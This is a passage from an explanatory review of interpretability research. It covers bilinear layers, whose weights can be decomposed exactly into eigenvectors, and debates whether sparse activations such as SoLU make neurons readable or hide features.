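The designs described so far are meant to make individual neurons readable. A bilinear layer makes the weights easier to analyse, whether or not its neurons are readable. Lee Sharkey suggested this use of bilinear layers in 2023, and *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gave an early demonstration. *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) developed it further.

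A bilinear neuron multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (w · x)(v · x). This is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, and so is any weighted combination of such neurons. For any direction in the layer's output, one can therefore collect all the weights into a single symmetric matrix Q that gives the strength of each interaction. The output in that direction is

xᵀQx = Σ λᵢ (uᵢ · x)²

where uᵢ are the eigenvectors of Q, which are perpendicular directions in the input, and λᵢ are their eigenvalues. The formula describes the layer exactly, without any examples of its activations. For a ReLU layer, the equivalent matrix depends on which neurons are on, so no single matrix describes every input.

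For instance, the product x₁x₂ acts as a logical AND when both inputs are 0 or 1. It can be rewritten as

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

so it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of the same size. If only one input is present, the two terms cancel. If both are present, only the positive term remains.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this structure in a six-layer language model trained on simple stories. One output feature combines input features for negation, such as "not", with features that make words like "bad" more likely. The output feature makes words like "good" more likely instead. Its two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66. They say they picked this circuit as a clear example. But in larger models with 12 and 16 layers, two eigenvectors were also enough to approximate most output features fairly well on the inputs where those features were active.

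Researchers studying classifiers of handwritten digits found from the weights alone that a model relied too much on a few pixels near the edge of the image. They then built patterns that exploited this and made the model misclassify digits. Analysing weights is useful because methods based on activations can miss behaviour that doesn't occur in the examples a researcher uses.

Bilinear layers appear to reduce performance only slightly. In language models, they do better than ReLU layers and slightly worse than SwiGLU layers. In tests by Pearce and colleagues, they reached the same loss for equal training time and a marginally higher loss for equal amounts of data. Sparse weights reduce performance much more.

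But bilinear layers don't remove superposition. Like the quadratic toy model described earlier, they are nonlinear but have no threshold, and features in that model still shared dimensions. Pearce and colleagues first had to train sparse autoencoders to find meaningful directions in deeper language models. The eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular, which may be a poor fit when many overlapping features interact. Still, once researchers know the features, they can calculate how a bilinear layer combines them instead of estimating it from examples.

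### Whether sparsity helps, hides features or is unnecessary

The evidence that sparser activations help is strongest when the network also has more neurons or fewer connections. The circuits in weight-sparse transformers are the best evidence, because the researchers checked them by removing parts and predicting mistakes. Activation sparsity alone has weaker support. Human raters preferred SoLU neurons, but the chess scores are evidence against a benefit, and forcing only one neuron to fire at a time didn't produce clean neurons.

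SoLU with LayerNorm probably hides features, since the arithmetic allows it and the check on the left-and-right neuron found the expected pattern. But nobody has measured how much those hidden features matter. One test would be to set the small activations after the LayerNorm to zero and measure how much the loss rises. If it rose much more than in an ordinary model with the same share of activations removed, the readable part of the SoLU neurons would be missing much of the computation. The same concern applies to any design that researchers judge only by its strongest activations. If they relied on the readable neurons of such a model in a safety check, they could miss whatever it computes with weak activations.

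The view that special designs are unnecessary rests on the 2026 measurements in which most ordinary neurons seemed to have one main function. If those measurements are right, the 35% of neurons that raters could interpret in ordinary models in 2022 reflects the limits of a two-minute inspection more than the neurons themselves. Ordinary models may also become sparser without special designs. *Uncovering Intra-expert Activation Sparsity for Efficient Mixture-of-Expert Model Execution* (2026) cites evidence that the share of active neurons falls as models grow, whatever their activation function.

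Researchers disagree about whether ordinary neurons are readable. *NeuronScope* (2026) still describes polysemantic neurons as widespread in language models. It splits each neuron's activations into several meanings before describing them, and these descriptions predicted the activations better than single-pass descriptions did. This shows that many neurons need more than a short label, but better predictions alone don't show whether the extra meanings are unrelated features or variations of one function.

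Even if most neurons turn out to be readable, sparse weights and bilinear layers could still be useful. Knowing what each neuron does isn't enough to explain how thousands of them combine to produce an answer, and these designs make the combinations easier to trace. SoLU would be less useful in that case, because its main benefit was making individual neurons easier to describe.
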